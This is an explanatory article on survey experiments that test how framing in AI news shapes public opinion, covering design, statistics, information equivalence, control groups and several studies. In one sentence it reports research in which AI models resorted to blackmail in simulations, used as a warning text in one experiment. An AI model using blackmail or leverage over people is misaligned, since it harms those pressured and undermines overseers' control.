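# Vignette-based survey experiments on AI news: how framing effects are designed, validated and limited

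## What a framing experiment on AI news is

A framing experiment on AI news is a survey in which researchers randomly assign people to read different news-like texts about artificial intelligence (AI) and then ask everyone the same questions. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the texts caused the difference. Communication scholars and political scientists use the method to test whether news coverage can change what people think of AI's risks and benefits, and what they want governments to do about AI.

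### A worked example

Suppose that 2,000 people take an online survey. A computer picks half of them at random to read a short report that an AI system has found a promising cancer drug. The other half read that an AI system has leaked patient records. Everyone then rates their support for government regulation of AI from 1 (none) to 7 (very strong). Readers of the drug story average 4.6, readers of the leak story 5.0. (These figures are invented.)

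Each text is a *vignette*: a short description of an event or development, here written like a news item, that survey respondents read. Each version of the experiment is a *condition*, and this one has two. The *treatment effect* is the average difference in answers that assignment to one condition rather than the other causes. The estimate of it is the difference in means:

5.0 − 4.6 = 0.4 points

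Another 2,000 people would not have produced exactly 0.4, because answers vary from person to person. Say the standard deviation, a measure of that spread, is 1.6 in both groups. The standard error, which measures how far the difference would typically stray if someone repeated the survey with new respondents, is then

SE = √(1.6²/1,000 + 1.6²/1,000) ≈ 0.07

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of 0.4, from 0.26 to 0.54. Zero lies well outside it, so chance is a poor explanation of the gap. With 100 people in each group, the standard error would be 0.23 and the interval would run from −0.04 to 0.84. That interval includes zero, so the same gap would be weak evidence of an effect.

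Whether 0.4 is a lot is a separate matter. Researchers usually divide the difference by the standard deviation to get a *standardised effect*, written d, which lets them compare studies that use different answer scales:

d = 0.4 / 1.6 = 0.25

If the answers followed bell curves, a randomly picked reader of the leak story would favour regulation more than a randomly picked reader of the drug story about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if the texts had no effect. The effect is real, but the two groups' answers overlap almost entirely.

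The difference between the groups can be read as an effect of the stories because a computer randomly assigned each respondent one of them. Each respondent has two possible answers, one she would give after the drug story and one she would give after the leak story, but researchers can observe only one. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in everything that came before the reading, including age, politics, earlier opinions of AI, and traits no one thought to measure. One group's mean can therefore stand in for how the other group would have answered after reading the same story. The comparison would not work if readers chose their own story. People already uneasy about AI might pick the leak story and answer 5.0 whatever it said, while more relaxed people picked the drug story and answered 4.6. The groups would still differ by 0.4 points, even though neither story had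 changed anyone's answer.

Randomisation does not show which part of a text caused the effect. *Internal validity* is the degree to which the intended difference between the texts, and nothing else, caused the difference between the groups. The example has low internal validity if the aim was to compare good news about AI with bad news, because the stories also differ in subject, and a data leak brings regulation to mind in a way that a drug discovery does not. *External validity* is the degree to which a result holds for other people, texts, outcomes, places and times. The 0.4-point difference might disappear within a week, or might never appear among people who only glance at a headline.

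### Frames, and two ways of varying them

A *frame* is the aspect of a subject that a text emphasizes. Most researchers cite the definition by the communication scholar Robert Entman, who wrote in 1993 that to frame is to select "some aspects of a perceived reality" and make them more salient. This promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally or what to do about it. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) builds on this definition in one of the first framing experiments on AI with a national sample.

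Not everyone uses the word this way. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, lists seven definitions and distinguishes two meanings: frames in communication, the words and images a speaker uses, and frames in thought, what a person sees as relevant to a situation. An experimenter controls the frames in communication but has to infer the frames in thought from readers' answers.

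Druckman also distinguishes two kinds of framing effect. *Equivalence framing* (his word is "equivalency") means putting logically identical information in different ways, such as 95% employment and 5% unemployment. A famous example is the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's problem about a disease that will kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain. The other offers a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, which also comes to 200 on average. Of the people who read this version, 72% chose the certain option. A second group read the same options described as deaths, with 400 people dying for certain or a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. In this group, 78% took the gamble and 22% chose the certain option, 50 percentage points lower than in the first group.

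*Emphasis framing* means stressing different considerations or facts about the same subject, so the messages differ in content and not just in wording. For example, a candidate who talks about either the economy or foreign affairs leads voters to judge all the candidates on that issue.

The border between equivalence and emphasis framing is not always sharp. Druckman discusses question order in surveys as a borderline case. In one American survey, 36% of respondents agreed that the United States should admit Communist newspaper reporters when that question came first. The figure was 73% among people who had first answered whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. Druckman places the case nearer to emphasis, even though the identical wording looks like equivalence, because the earlier question brings a new consideration, even-handedness, to mind.

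Most experiments on AI news use emphasis framing because journalists covering AI usually choose which event to report, whom to quote, and whether the second paragraph concerns cures or leaks. They seldom have to choose between two equivalent statements of a percentage, as in an equivalence experiment that tells one group a diagnostic system gets 90% of scans right and the other that it gets 10% wrong. Similarly, Druckman (2001) argues in *On the Limits of Framing Effects* that political scientists and communication scholars relaxed the strict definition because the looser one better fits how people argue about politics.

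This made their results harder to interpret. When two wordings carry identical information, only the wording can explain a difference in answers, but when two texts stress different facts, some readers will have learned something. Druckman distinguishes persuasion, which changes what a person believes, from framing, which changes how much a belief counts. Persuasion might convince someone that a new housing development will help the local economy, while framing might lead them to weigh the economy more than the environment in judging the development, whatever its economic effect. The invented experiment above mixes the two. Readers who didn't know that AI systems could leak medical records have gained a new belief, while those who already knew may be giving it more weight. The 0.4 points include both effects, and a single question about regulation cannot separate them.

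Someone who favors a policy when it is described as giving 95% employment but rejects it when it is described as giving 5% unemployment is being inconsistent. An emphasis effect alone, however, is not evidence of gullibility, because wanting more regulation after reading about a leak may be perfectly sensible.

### Where the method came from

The vignette comes from sociology. Peter Rossi and colleagues, whose book on the method appeared in 1982, built descriptions of people or households by systematically combining attributes. Ten levels of income, fifty occupations for the head of a household, fifty for the spouse, two races and ten family sizes already yield 500,000 different households. No one can judge that many, so Rossi proposed that each respondent judge a small random sample and that the researcher pool the judgments to estimate how much each attribute mattered. Experiments on AI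 news also vary descriptions systematically, but most use only a few versions because a news article takes longer to write and read than a line about a household.

A well-known early model for experiments that vary news stories comes from political science. In *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, 1997), participants watched one of two local news stories about a rally by the Ku Klux Klan, the American white-supremacist organisation. One story treated the rally as a matter of free speech, the other as a disruption of public order. Those who watched the free-speech story expressed more tolerance for the Klan, and a second experiment with a simulated electronic news service gave the same result.

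The design is tighter than the drug-and-leak example because both groups learned about the same kind of event. According to Druckman, who obtained the materials, each story mentioned several considerations and stressed one. Nelson and colleagues also tried to find out why the answers changed, and they found that the stories affected how important participants thought public order was. Druckman takes this shift in weight to be what distinguishes framing from persuasion, and few experiments have measured it so directly. The measurements did not support the theory that a frame works by making certain ideas come to mind more easily, since the ideas of free speech and public order were no more accessible after one story than after the other.

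### The two usual frames for AI

Experiments on AI news have most often compared a "social progress" frame with a "Pandora's box" frame. Both predate the current interest in AI and appear in the communication scholar Matthew Nisbet's list of eight frames that recur in news about science, from nuclear energy to climate change. The social progress frame presents a technology as solving problems and improving lives. The Pandora's box frame, also called "Frankenstein's monster" or "runaway science", presents it as escaping control and heading for disaster. The other six frames concern economic competitiveness, morality, scientific uncertainty, public accountability, a middle way between opposing sides, and conflict, meaning who is ahead in the contest.

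Obozintsev (2018), in *From Skynet to Siri*, a master's thesis at the University of Delaware, applied Nisbet's list of frames to AI. Social progress appeared in 43 of the 64 news items in her sample and Pandora's box in 21. These were the two most common frames, so she chose them for an experiment. In Nisbet's scheme, any frame can be used to argue for or against a technology, or to take no side. In the AI experiments, however, social progress is always the favourable text and Pandora's box the hostile one, so comparing the two frames also means comparing praise with alarm.

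Bingaman and colleagues then tested the two frames, progress and Pandora's box, on 1,936 US adults in March 2020, using a single sentence for each. In the progress version, AI can "make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems"; in the Pandora's box version, it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a control group read only a neutral definition of AI. Some respondents also saw pictures of virtual assistants, household robots or film villains. On a scale of support for AI from 0 to 4, the progress group averaged 2.59, the control group 2.50 and the Pandora's box group 2.41.

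The gap of 0.18 between the two frames is about three standard errors by the formula above, and Bingaman and colleagues count it as a real effect, with d = 0.17. (The printed means and standard deviations give a d nearer 0.20.) But each frame differs from the control group by only 0.09, about one and a half standard errors, which chance could easily produce. So the two sentences did push opinion apart, but the data cannot show whether hope raised support, fear lowered it, or each accounted for half the gap. Without a control group, as in the invented experiment, researchers could not even try to separate these explanations.

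In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) randomly assigned 862 people in Germany to versions of a news-style article about a chatbot that answered patients' questions better than doctors did. Some versions stressed benefits to society, while others stressed uncertainty, harm and accountability. Readers of the versions that stressed benefits placed more trust in AI.

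### What polls and content analyses leave open

An opinion poll measures how many people hold a view. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026), for example, found mixed opinions of AI's risks and benefits among 2,519 US adults in October 2025. A poll doesn't show where those opinions came from, and asking people about their reading habits does not fully settle the question. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, found that Americans bring up both social progress and Pandora's box when they describe AI in their own words, and that those who follow technology news are more likely to mention each. The news may have taught them these frames, or people who already think a good deal about AI, hopefully or otherwise, may also read more about it. Brewer and colleagues surveyed a panel and found that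 technology news use went along with later change in support for AI, which is better evidence than a one-time survey but still compares people who chose their own news.

A content analysis counts what appears in a sample of coverage but doesn't measure how readers respond. Obozintsev's thesis combines a content analysis with an experiment. After finding two frames, progress and Pandora's box, throughout the coverage, she edited a *New York Times* article about emotion-reading software into four versions (one with each frame, one with both and one with neither) and gave them to 176 students. Neither frame by itself had a detectable effect on emotions, perceptions or opinions. The article with both frames left readers somewhat more hopeful and enthusiastic, but this was the only detectable effect, and a single result at p = 0.03 among so many outcomes is weak evidence.

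A frame's frequency in the news is therefore a poor guide to its influence on readers. The thesis does not show that the frames have no effect, though. With about 88 students on each side of a comparison, the standard error of d is roughly 0.15, so the study would usually have missed an effect as small as the one Bingaman and colleagues later reported.

Unlike a pollster, an experimenter controls who reads what, but that control is also a weakness of the method. In ordinary life, people are not randomly assigned a news story and given a questionnaire straight afterwards. Druckman, defending his own laboratory experiments, concedes that the main worry is whether their results generalise beyond the laboratory. He therefore made his materials as realistic as he could, taking frames from real political debate, attributing them to well-known public figures, and presenting them in a way that participants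 would take for genuine. Obozintsev started with a published newspaper article, and Silva Luna and colleagues adapted theirs from a medical newspaper.

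## Choosing what differs between the versions

After finding a suitable article, an experimenter must decide how much of it to change. Changing one feature, such as the number of people an AI system harmed, gives a narrow result with a fairly clear cause. Replacing the whole story often gives a larger effect, but the experimenter can't trace it to a particular part of the text.

### Two headlines that differ in everything

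Suppose one group reads the first of these invented headlines and another group reads the second:

- Hospital's new AI tool spares nurses an hour of paperwork
- Police AI blunder jails innocent father for a month

The second headline has a harsher tone ("blunder"). It also reports different facts, since the first system worked and this one failed. The stakes are higher, a month in jail rather than an hour of paperwork, and the topic is policing rather than health care. A text that changes several things at once is called a *bundled treatment*, and researchers cannot attribute its effect to any one of the changes.

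Say that support for developing AI, on a scale from 1 to 7, is 0.6 points lower in the second group. If the four differences simply add up, then

tone + facts + severity + topic = −0.6

which is one equation with four unknowns. Each difference might contribute −0.15. Or the topic might account for the whole gap, because people dislike police use of AI however well it works. The harsh tone could even have raised support, if readers resented it, while the other three pulled harder the other way. Recruiting more respondents would narrow the confidence interval around −0.6 but would not help to divide it up.

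To isolate severity, the researcher could write "Hospital AI tool misreads scans of 12 patients" and change only the number, to 1,200. To isolate tone, she could keep the 12 patients and replace "misreads" with "botches". Pairing each verb with each number would test both in one survey.

Versions that differ in only one feature are not always the better choice. In a real newspaper, bad news about AI may well differ from good news in tone, facts and topic at once. A researcher who wants to know whether a critical article as a whole changes opinion should therefore test the whole article, but should not report the result as the effect of "negative tone", since the facts or topic could also have caused it.

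Even careful editing may leave a bundle behind. Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, point out that nobody can alter a text's tone directly. A writer can only alter the words, and new words may bring in something else. Write Y(z, b) for the average answer to a text, where z is 1 if the tone is harsh and 0 if it is mild, and b stands for everything else about the text that matters to readers. Comparing a harsh text with a mild one then gives

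Y(1, b₁) − Y(0, b₀) = [Y(1, b₁) − Y(0, b₁)] + [Y(0, b₁) − Y(0, b₀)]

The first bracket is the effect of harshness, and the second is the effect of any other differences between the texts. Random assignment doesn't remove the second effect, because it balances the groups of readers but doesn't make the texts alike. That effect disappears only if the other features are the same in both texts or don't influence the answers. Even then, the experiment has measured the effect of harshness in only one story, and the effect might differ in another. Fong and Grimmer reviewed the text-based experiments that two leading political science journals published between 2015 and 2019. In 66% of the 29 survey experiments, other differences between the texts may have affected the results, and 97% used a single text per condition.

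### What readers fill in for themselves

There is a further difficulty, and it would remain even if the two texts differed in exactly one respect. Readers draw conclusions from what a text tells them about things it leaves out. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give the name *information equivalence* to the condition that rules this out. If Z is the version a person reads and B is what she believes about the background of the story, the condition is

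B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0)

for every respondent. The name resembles equivalence framing but means something else. In equivalence framing both texts give the same information. Here the texts give different information on one point, and readers must not infer anything further from it.

Suppose a vignette describes a hospital AI system that a regulator either "has approved" or "has not approved", and the researcher wants to know how much approval matters to trust. Neither version mentions who made the system. A reader thinks that half of all such systems come from large, established companies, and that regulators have approved 80% of those but only 40% of the rest. By Bayes' rule, her belief that an established company made this one becomes

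- 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 67% if she reads "has approved"
- 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 25% if she reads "has not approved"

One word has moved her belief about the maker by 42 percentage points. If readers trust an established company's system by one point more on the answer scale, 0.42 points of the measured effect of approval are really an effect of the imagined company. (All these numbers are invented.)

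Readers tend to infer unstated details from the one that a vignette varies. In July 2015 Dafoe and colleagues showed 3,080 Americans a vignette about a country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. Half read that the country was a democracy and half that it was not. When asked about ten features the basic vignette left open, the two groups answered differently on all ten. People who had read "democracy" were more likely to picture a rich, white, Christian country that was allied with the United States and had no large oil reserves. Any difference between the groups in willingness to attack the country might come from those assumptions rather than from democracy itself.

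Whether this is a flaw depends on the research question. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish experiments on how people react to a piece of information from experiments on how they react to a fact with everything else held constant. If a researcher asks how the headline "Regulator approves hospital AI" affects its readers, their guesses about the maker are not a problem, because readers of the real headline would make the same guesses. They are a problem only if she concludes that approval itself raises trust. Even then, some inferences are part of approval's effect. If approval forces companies to fix errors, this includes the belief that an approved system makes fewer errors.

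### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to ask people to treat the scenario as general and not to think of a real case. Dafoe and colleagues tried this with a random part of their sample, and it did not noticeably change what readers assumed.

A second remedy is to state the background facts in every version, for instance that a large, established company built the system. In the nuclear vignette, stating the country's alliances, trade and military strength reduced the differences in readers' beliefs about those points and closely related ones, such as joint military exercises, but seldom removed them. Beliefs about religion, race, region, wealth and oil differed as much as before. Each added fact also makes the text longer, and some combinations are hard to believe. A fixed detail can even increase a difference between versions. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of setting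 the nuclear story in the Middle East, where religion and type of government are more closely linked than in the world at large, so readers would infer more about religion from the word "democracy" than they did before. Naming a real company in an AI vignette would fix many background facts at once, but readers would bring their opinions of that company.

Dafoe and colleagues devised a design in which chance decides, within the story, which version happens. In their vignette, the country had been a fragile democracy until an officer shot at its president. In one condition the president died and the army took over; in the other he survived, and so did the democracy. Because luck separated the two outcomes, readers had little reason to imagine two different kinds of country, and most of the differences in background beliefs shrank. An AI vignette could have two similar hospitals draw lots for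 the only available copy of a diagnostic system. The drawback is that the story becomes narrow and slightly odd. The result applies to countries where a single assassination can end a democracy, and a president who has survived a shooting may win sympathy for reasons unrelated to elections. Dafoe and colleagues checked this with a reversed version, in which the target was a dictator and his death brought democracy, and the conclusion held. Even a lottery can leave some differences in background beliefs. Some remained in another experiment, where an employer gave out childcare places by lot, perhaps because people told that they had won assumed there were more places to win.

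Researchers can also measure what readers assumed. A *placebo question* asks about something that the changed detail should not affect in reality, such as "How likely is it that a large, established company made this system?" If the two groups answer differently, the versions are not information equivalent. A good placebo question concerns a belief that the text could plausibly shift and that would influence the main answer. Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, in *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, treat such questions as one of several types of test for the assumptions behind a research design. In economics, Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart (2023), in *Designing Information Provision Experiments*, note that people who receive information about inflation also revise their expectations of economic growth, and they advise measuring such side effects.

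Placebo questions take up survey time, and they can detect a problem but not fix it. Equal answers are reassuring only about the beliefs the researcher asked about, and a real difference can easily go unnoticed in a small sample. A failed test doesn't by itself invalidate an experiment, but the researcher has to argue which way the imagined background would shift the answers, and by how much. In the nuclear study, the plain vignette, the detailed one and the one with the assassination attempt all led to the same conclusion, that people are less willing to attack a democracy.

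### One sentence or four hundred words

The best-known experiments on AI frames change far more than a single detail. Even the one-sentence frames that Bingaman and colleagues used in 2020 differ in more than one way. The Pandora's box sentence raises the end of humanity, a much larger harm than any of the benefits in the progress sentence, so the two differ in how much is at stake as well as in slant.

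Bingaman and colleagues also varied the pictures, crossing the four text conditions with four picture conditions (virtual assistants, household robots, film villains or no picture). This let them separate the effect of the pictures from that of the text. The pictures had no detectable effect on their own, but they did matter in combination with the text. On a scale from 0 to 4, support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the progress sentence with the virtual assistants and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the Pandora's box sentence with the film villains.

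That gap of 0.48 is larger than the overall gap of 0.18 between the two sentences partly because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 groups of about 120 people each. Given the spread of answers in this survey, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.3 between those extremes. The statistical test for the combination of text and picture gives p = 0.01, so the combination probably has an effect, though one smaller than 0.48.

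Bingaman and colleagues suggested that fuller treatments, such as frames inside news stories, might have stronger effects. An experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 tested mock news articles. In May 2024, the researchers surveyed 3,165 people from an online panel matched to the US census. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI, and a control group of 1,330 read nothing more. Another 829 people read a 426-word article with the headline "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", and 877 read a hostile article of 405 words. Both articles covered the same topics, including jobs, health care, public safety and education. On education, the favorable article promised lessons tailored to each pupil, while the hostile one warned that students might never learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers.

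All answers were on scales from 1 to 7. Compared with the control group, the favourable article raised the average score on five questions about AI's future impact by 0.40 points, and the hostile article lowered it by 0.80. The favourable article raised agreement that AI's benefits outweigh its risks by 0.24 points, and the hostile article lowered it by 0.67. The published text gives the same two figures for support for developing AI. The hostile article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points. Its readers agreed less (by 0.22 points) that science solves more problems than it creates, and more (by 0.31) that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI. The favourable article had no detectable effect on these last three views.

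These effects are much larger than those of 2020. According to the report on the mock-article experiment, 59% of people in the earlier experiment supported AI's development after the progress sentence, 55% after the Pandora's box sentence and 58% after neither. As a share of the scale's length, the gap between the opposing texts was about 5% in 2020 (0.18 / 4) and about 15% for support for AI's development in 2024 ((0.24 + 0.67) / 6).

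The two experiments differed in several ways, so comparing their results doesn't show that articles work three times as well as sentences. The articles were longer, made more arguments and went into more detail. The second survey also used a different panel and different questions, and it took place after the arrival of ChatGPT. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning some people the sentence and others the article.

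The researchers acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of any single argument in the mock-article experiment. Most of an article's effect might have come from one passage, such as the lesson about writing skills or the passage on surveillance. It is also unclear why the hostile article had the larger effect. Bad news may persuade more than good news, but the hostile article may also have described graver or less familiar things than the favourable one, since matching articles on topic and length does not make them equal in severity.

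### What to compare the article with

The size and meaning of an effect depend on what the comparison group reads. Without its control group, the mock-article experiment would have shown a gap of 0.91 points in support for AI's development, but not that the hostile article accounted for nearly three quarters of it. In the invented figures below, people who read a hostile article about AI average 4.1 on support for its development.

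| The comparison group reads | Its average | Estimated effect of the hostile article | What the estimate means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.7 | −0.6 | Reading the hostile article instead of going straight to the questions |
| A neutral article about AI | 4.5 | −0.4 | The hostile slant, among people who are reading about AI anyway |
| A favourable article about AI | 4.9 | −0.8 | The distance between the two slants |
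| News on another subject | 4.6 | −0.5 | Reading hostile AI news instead of other news |

All four estimates are correct, and a press release could pick the largest.

A control group that reads nothing provides a baseline, but it differs from the treatment group in more than the message. Its members don't spend two minutes on an article, get bored, or have AI brought to mind. Both experiments above gave their control groups only a definition of AI, which is close to no text. The lack of text matters little when the treatment adds one sentence and more when it adds 400 words. In the mock-article experiment, the researchers also ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article page. The control group had no article to rush through, so the people left in the article groups may have been more patient, on average, than the control group.

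Haaland and colleagues, writing about factual information and not news, compare control groups that receive nothing with control groups that receive different information on the same subject. When the control group receives nothing, the estimate depends mainly on people whose earlier beliefs were far from the information, since those who already knew it have little to revise. Giving both the treatment and control groups information also evens out side effects such as attention and emotion. A control group that receives nothing is still the right choice for deciding whether to publish something or stay silent.

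Calling an article about AI "neutral" is a judgment, since an article on how neural networks learn might reassure one reader and alarm another. Researchers can avoid this problem by using news on a subject other than AI, which they often call a *placebo*, after the pill with no active ingredient. (A placebo question is different and concerns what readers assumed.) The choice of subject still matters, since a story about a flood could lower a reader's mood and a recipe could lift it. Porter and Velez (2021), in *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, found that published experiments use placebos inconsistently. They recommend averaging over many texts when researchers don't know exactly what the placebo should correct for, and they used the language model GPT-2 to produce 5,000 texts for two experiments with 2,975 people in all.

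Comparing AI news with other news also requires an outcome that means the same thing in both groups. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) assigned 1,491 US adults to read three short texts about advances in either AI or other science. Both sets covered language, medicine and love. After each text, people rated their agreement with the statement "I trust this innovation/advance based on the information provided" from 1 to 5, so the two groups were rating different advances. Trust was lower in the AI group by 0.75 standard deviations for language, 0.23 for medicine and 1.22 for love.

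These differences are huge by the standards of framing research, but they don't show a change in trust in AI, because the two groups rated different things. On language, the AI group read about the models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while the other group read that babies learn language from its rhythm. On love, one group judged chatbot companions such as Replika, and the other judged research on the brain chemistry of romance. People may distrust a chatbot companion because it could let them down as a product, a concern that doesn't apply to a finding about oxytocin. The texts also came from different outlets, and the comparison text on medicine lacked its source line by mistake. Before reading, one group rated its awareness of AI and the other its awareness of science.

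The gap was smallest in medicine, where the two texts were most alike: one described an algorithm that detects cervical cancer from images, and the other an experimental mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer. Nikolova and Angrisani suggest that people may welcome AI in medicine because it could save lives. That may be right, but a closer match between the texts would also produce a smaller gap. A better experiment would describe the same cancer test in both versions, attributing it to an AI system in one and to a new laboratory method in the other. To learn whether AI news changes trust in AI, researchers should also ask both groups the same question about AI.

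### When everyone reads the same texts

Some vignette studies show every participant the same vignettes. Kox and Beretta (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Incidents*, showed 139 people five vignettes about generative AI incidents. They measured attitudes to AI and trust in AI chatbots before and after, and both fell significantly.

The design has a real advantage. Each person serves as her own comparison, so stable differences between people drop out and a small sample can detect a modest change. But the change mixes two things:

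after − before = effect of the vignettes + change that would have happened anyway

Because little time passes between the two measurements, outside events are unlikely to change people's answers. The second term can still differ from zero, because people may answer a question differently the second time, or guess after five stories of misuse that the researchers expect their trust to have fallen. Suppose trust falls by 0.5 points in this group and by 0.2 points in a randomly chosen group that reads five neutral texts about AI between the same two sets of questions. The content of the incidents then accounts for 0.3 points, which researchers could not calculate without the second group.

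A single set of vignettes also cannot show which of the five incidents mattered, or whether the same incidents with a human culprit would have lowered trust in AI as much. Kox and Beretta found that the fall in trust was unrelated to AI literacy (how much people know about AI). But people with different levels of AI literacy also differ in many other ways, and a weak relationship could go undetected in a sample of 139.

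## Writing a text that reads like news

Once researchers have decided how the versions should differ, they have to write text that readers will take for news. They usually collect real articles, pick a typical kind of event, list its facts and write every version from that list. Some edit published articles instead, and some have a language model do the rewriting.

### Sampling real coverage

A content analysis shows which subjects and slants are common enough in the news to be worth imitating in a vignette. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, searched 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East for "AI" or "artificial intelligence". They found 48,201 articles from January 2022 to September 2024, but many mentioned AI only in passing, and some were about Air India. They had a language model name the three main topics of each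 article and kept the 8,924 articles with AI among them. To compare AI news with other news, they added 4,000 of the rejected articles, for a total of 12,924.

Two language models summed up the lesson of each article and rated the article as negative, neutral or positive. In North America the lessons more often concerned risk, greed and bias, and elsewhere progress, prosperity and cooperation. About 33% of North American articles on AI were negative, against 13% to 15% in the other regions, including India. But North American articles on other subjects were negative even more often, at 41%. North American articles were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson, though this gap shrank to 5 points when Piper and Pearman controlled for each article's sentiment.

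A negative vignette for American readers is thus realistic but not typical, since two thirds of the AI coverage was neutral or positive. Slant also varied by subject: North American articles about AI in politics, law and entertainment leaned negative, while those about health care, retail and finance were more favourable. Vignettes that copy this pattern are realistic, but they vary subject and slant together, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

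*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) can help researchers decide what to include in a single article. Trained coders read 399 articles from five US newspapers, published between 2009 and 2018. About 61% were *episodic*, meaning they reported a particular event or case, and 27% discussed AI in general. People from companies appeared as sources in 65% of the articles and scientists in 29%. The coders found only risks in 22% of the articles, only benefits in 24%, both in 25% and neither in 29%. Most framing experiments use one-sided texts, which therefore resemble fewer than half of the articles in this sample. Journalists described job losses and threats to privacy more concretely than any benefit, but were vague about threats to human existence.

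Chuan and colleagues drew articles from each newspaper in proportion to how many it had published, and most came from the *New York Times*. Similarly, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, found that *Forbes*, the *Hindustan Times* and the *Times of India* published far more about AI than other outlets did. A random draw from such an archive represents what outlets publish rather than what people read. If one site publishes 900 AI articles with 1,000 readers each and another publishes 100 with 50,000 readers each, the first supplies 90% of the articles but only 15% of the reads (0.9 million out of 5.9 million).

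### From a list of facts to an article

If the sample suggests that a public authority's use of AI is an ordinary news event, the writer draws up a list of invented facts about one such case. Since March, a city has used an AI system to check claims for housing benefit. The system has handled 40,000 claims, and the average wait has fallen from 21 days to 6. It wrongly rejected claims from 320 people, whom the city later paid. An official defends the system, and a tenants' group wants it scrapped.

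The favourable version could have the headline "AI cuts wait for housing benefit from 21 days to 6" and the critical one "City's AI wrongly rejected 320 benefit claims". Both articles contain every fact on the list, but the first opens with the shorter wait and the official, while the second opens with the errors and the tenants' group. Anyone who reads to the end gets the same information from either version, but readers who stop after the headline learn different things. If the writer leaves the errors out of the favourable version, the article looks more like one-sided news, but the experiment again mixes framing with persuasion.

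Next comes matching. Equal word counts are easy to check, but one article may still be harder to read than the other. A common measure is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates how many years of American schooling a text requires:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

A 300-word article with 15 sentences and 480 syllables scores 11.1 on the Flesch-Kincaid grade-level formula, while one of the same length with 20 sentences and 450 syllables scores 8.0. If the easier article changed more minds, that might be because more people finished it. The formula counts only words, sentences and syllables, so an article full of short, obscure words can get a low grade.

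A writer may also want to give several subjects the same slant. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) used positive and negative news articles about workplace robots in three contexts: autonomy, safety and job security. Readers rated the positive articles very differently from the negative ones. Context had no detectable overall effect on ratings, though the gap between positive and negative articles varied slightly by context.

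The outlet, byline and picture make a text look like news, and each can influence readers. A real newspaper's name carries its reputation, while an invented name may look suspicious. Bylines can also be the treatment. Naaman, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 1,970 people rate the same human-written news article, but varied the author's race and gender and a statement about AI assistance. In *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025), an experiment with 997 people, bylines that credited AI, alone or with a human, had no significant effect on credibility. The simplest course is to keep the outlet, byline and picture identical across versions or leave them out. An identical picture may still affect readers differently across versions, since its effect depended on the sentence beside it in the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues.

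### Editing published articles

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI as if it were human changes readers' views of it. Critics object to such *anthropomorphic* language because they expect it to mislead people about what AI can do. The researchers began with real articles.

The study used excerpts from three articles about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and three about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. The sources were explainers, news features and company announcements that neither praised nor attacked AI, and each set of excerpts was seven or eight pages long. Each set had two versions, which differed in their verbs and in who performs the action. For example, a model that "thinks about" a problem in one version "processes" it in the other, and AI that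 crafts content becomes AI that people use to produce content.

The two versions were supposed to state the same facts, which brings the design close to equivalence framing, but they did not always do so. In the humanlike version, recommendation systems strongly influence what people buy, whereas in the other, companies use the systems to influence people. Mentioning the companies gives readers someone to blame, and the survey asked about responsibility for harm, among other things.

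Hou and colleagues gave a fifth group unedited warnings: a report on catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety, a *New York Times* story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and research by the AI company Anthropic on models that resorted to blackmail in simulations. If even these texts had changed nobody's answers, finding no effect of wording would have meant little, because the survey might have been unable to detect any change.

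Between January and May 2026, 900 people in the United States took part, and 815 remained after a reading test. Before and after reading, they answered questions about who is responsible when AI does harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. The questions measured 13 outcomes.

Hou and colleagues analysed them with *Bayes factors*. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

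BF₀₁ = p(data | no effect) / p(data | some effect)

A Bayes factor of 5 here means that the data are five times as likely if the wording has no effect as if it has one. Hou and colleagues count values above 3 as moderate evidence, values above 10 as strong evidence and values between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive. With both technologies combined, they found moderate evidence that wording had no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, with Bayes factors from 3.8 to 9.2. The result for the other outcome, whether AI will become as good as human teachers, was inconclusive, with a Bayes factor of 1.8. Ratings of AI's impact on society differed by less than 0.03 points on a five-point scale between the two wordings.

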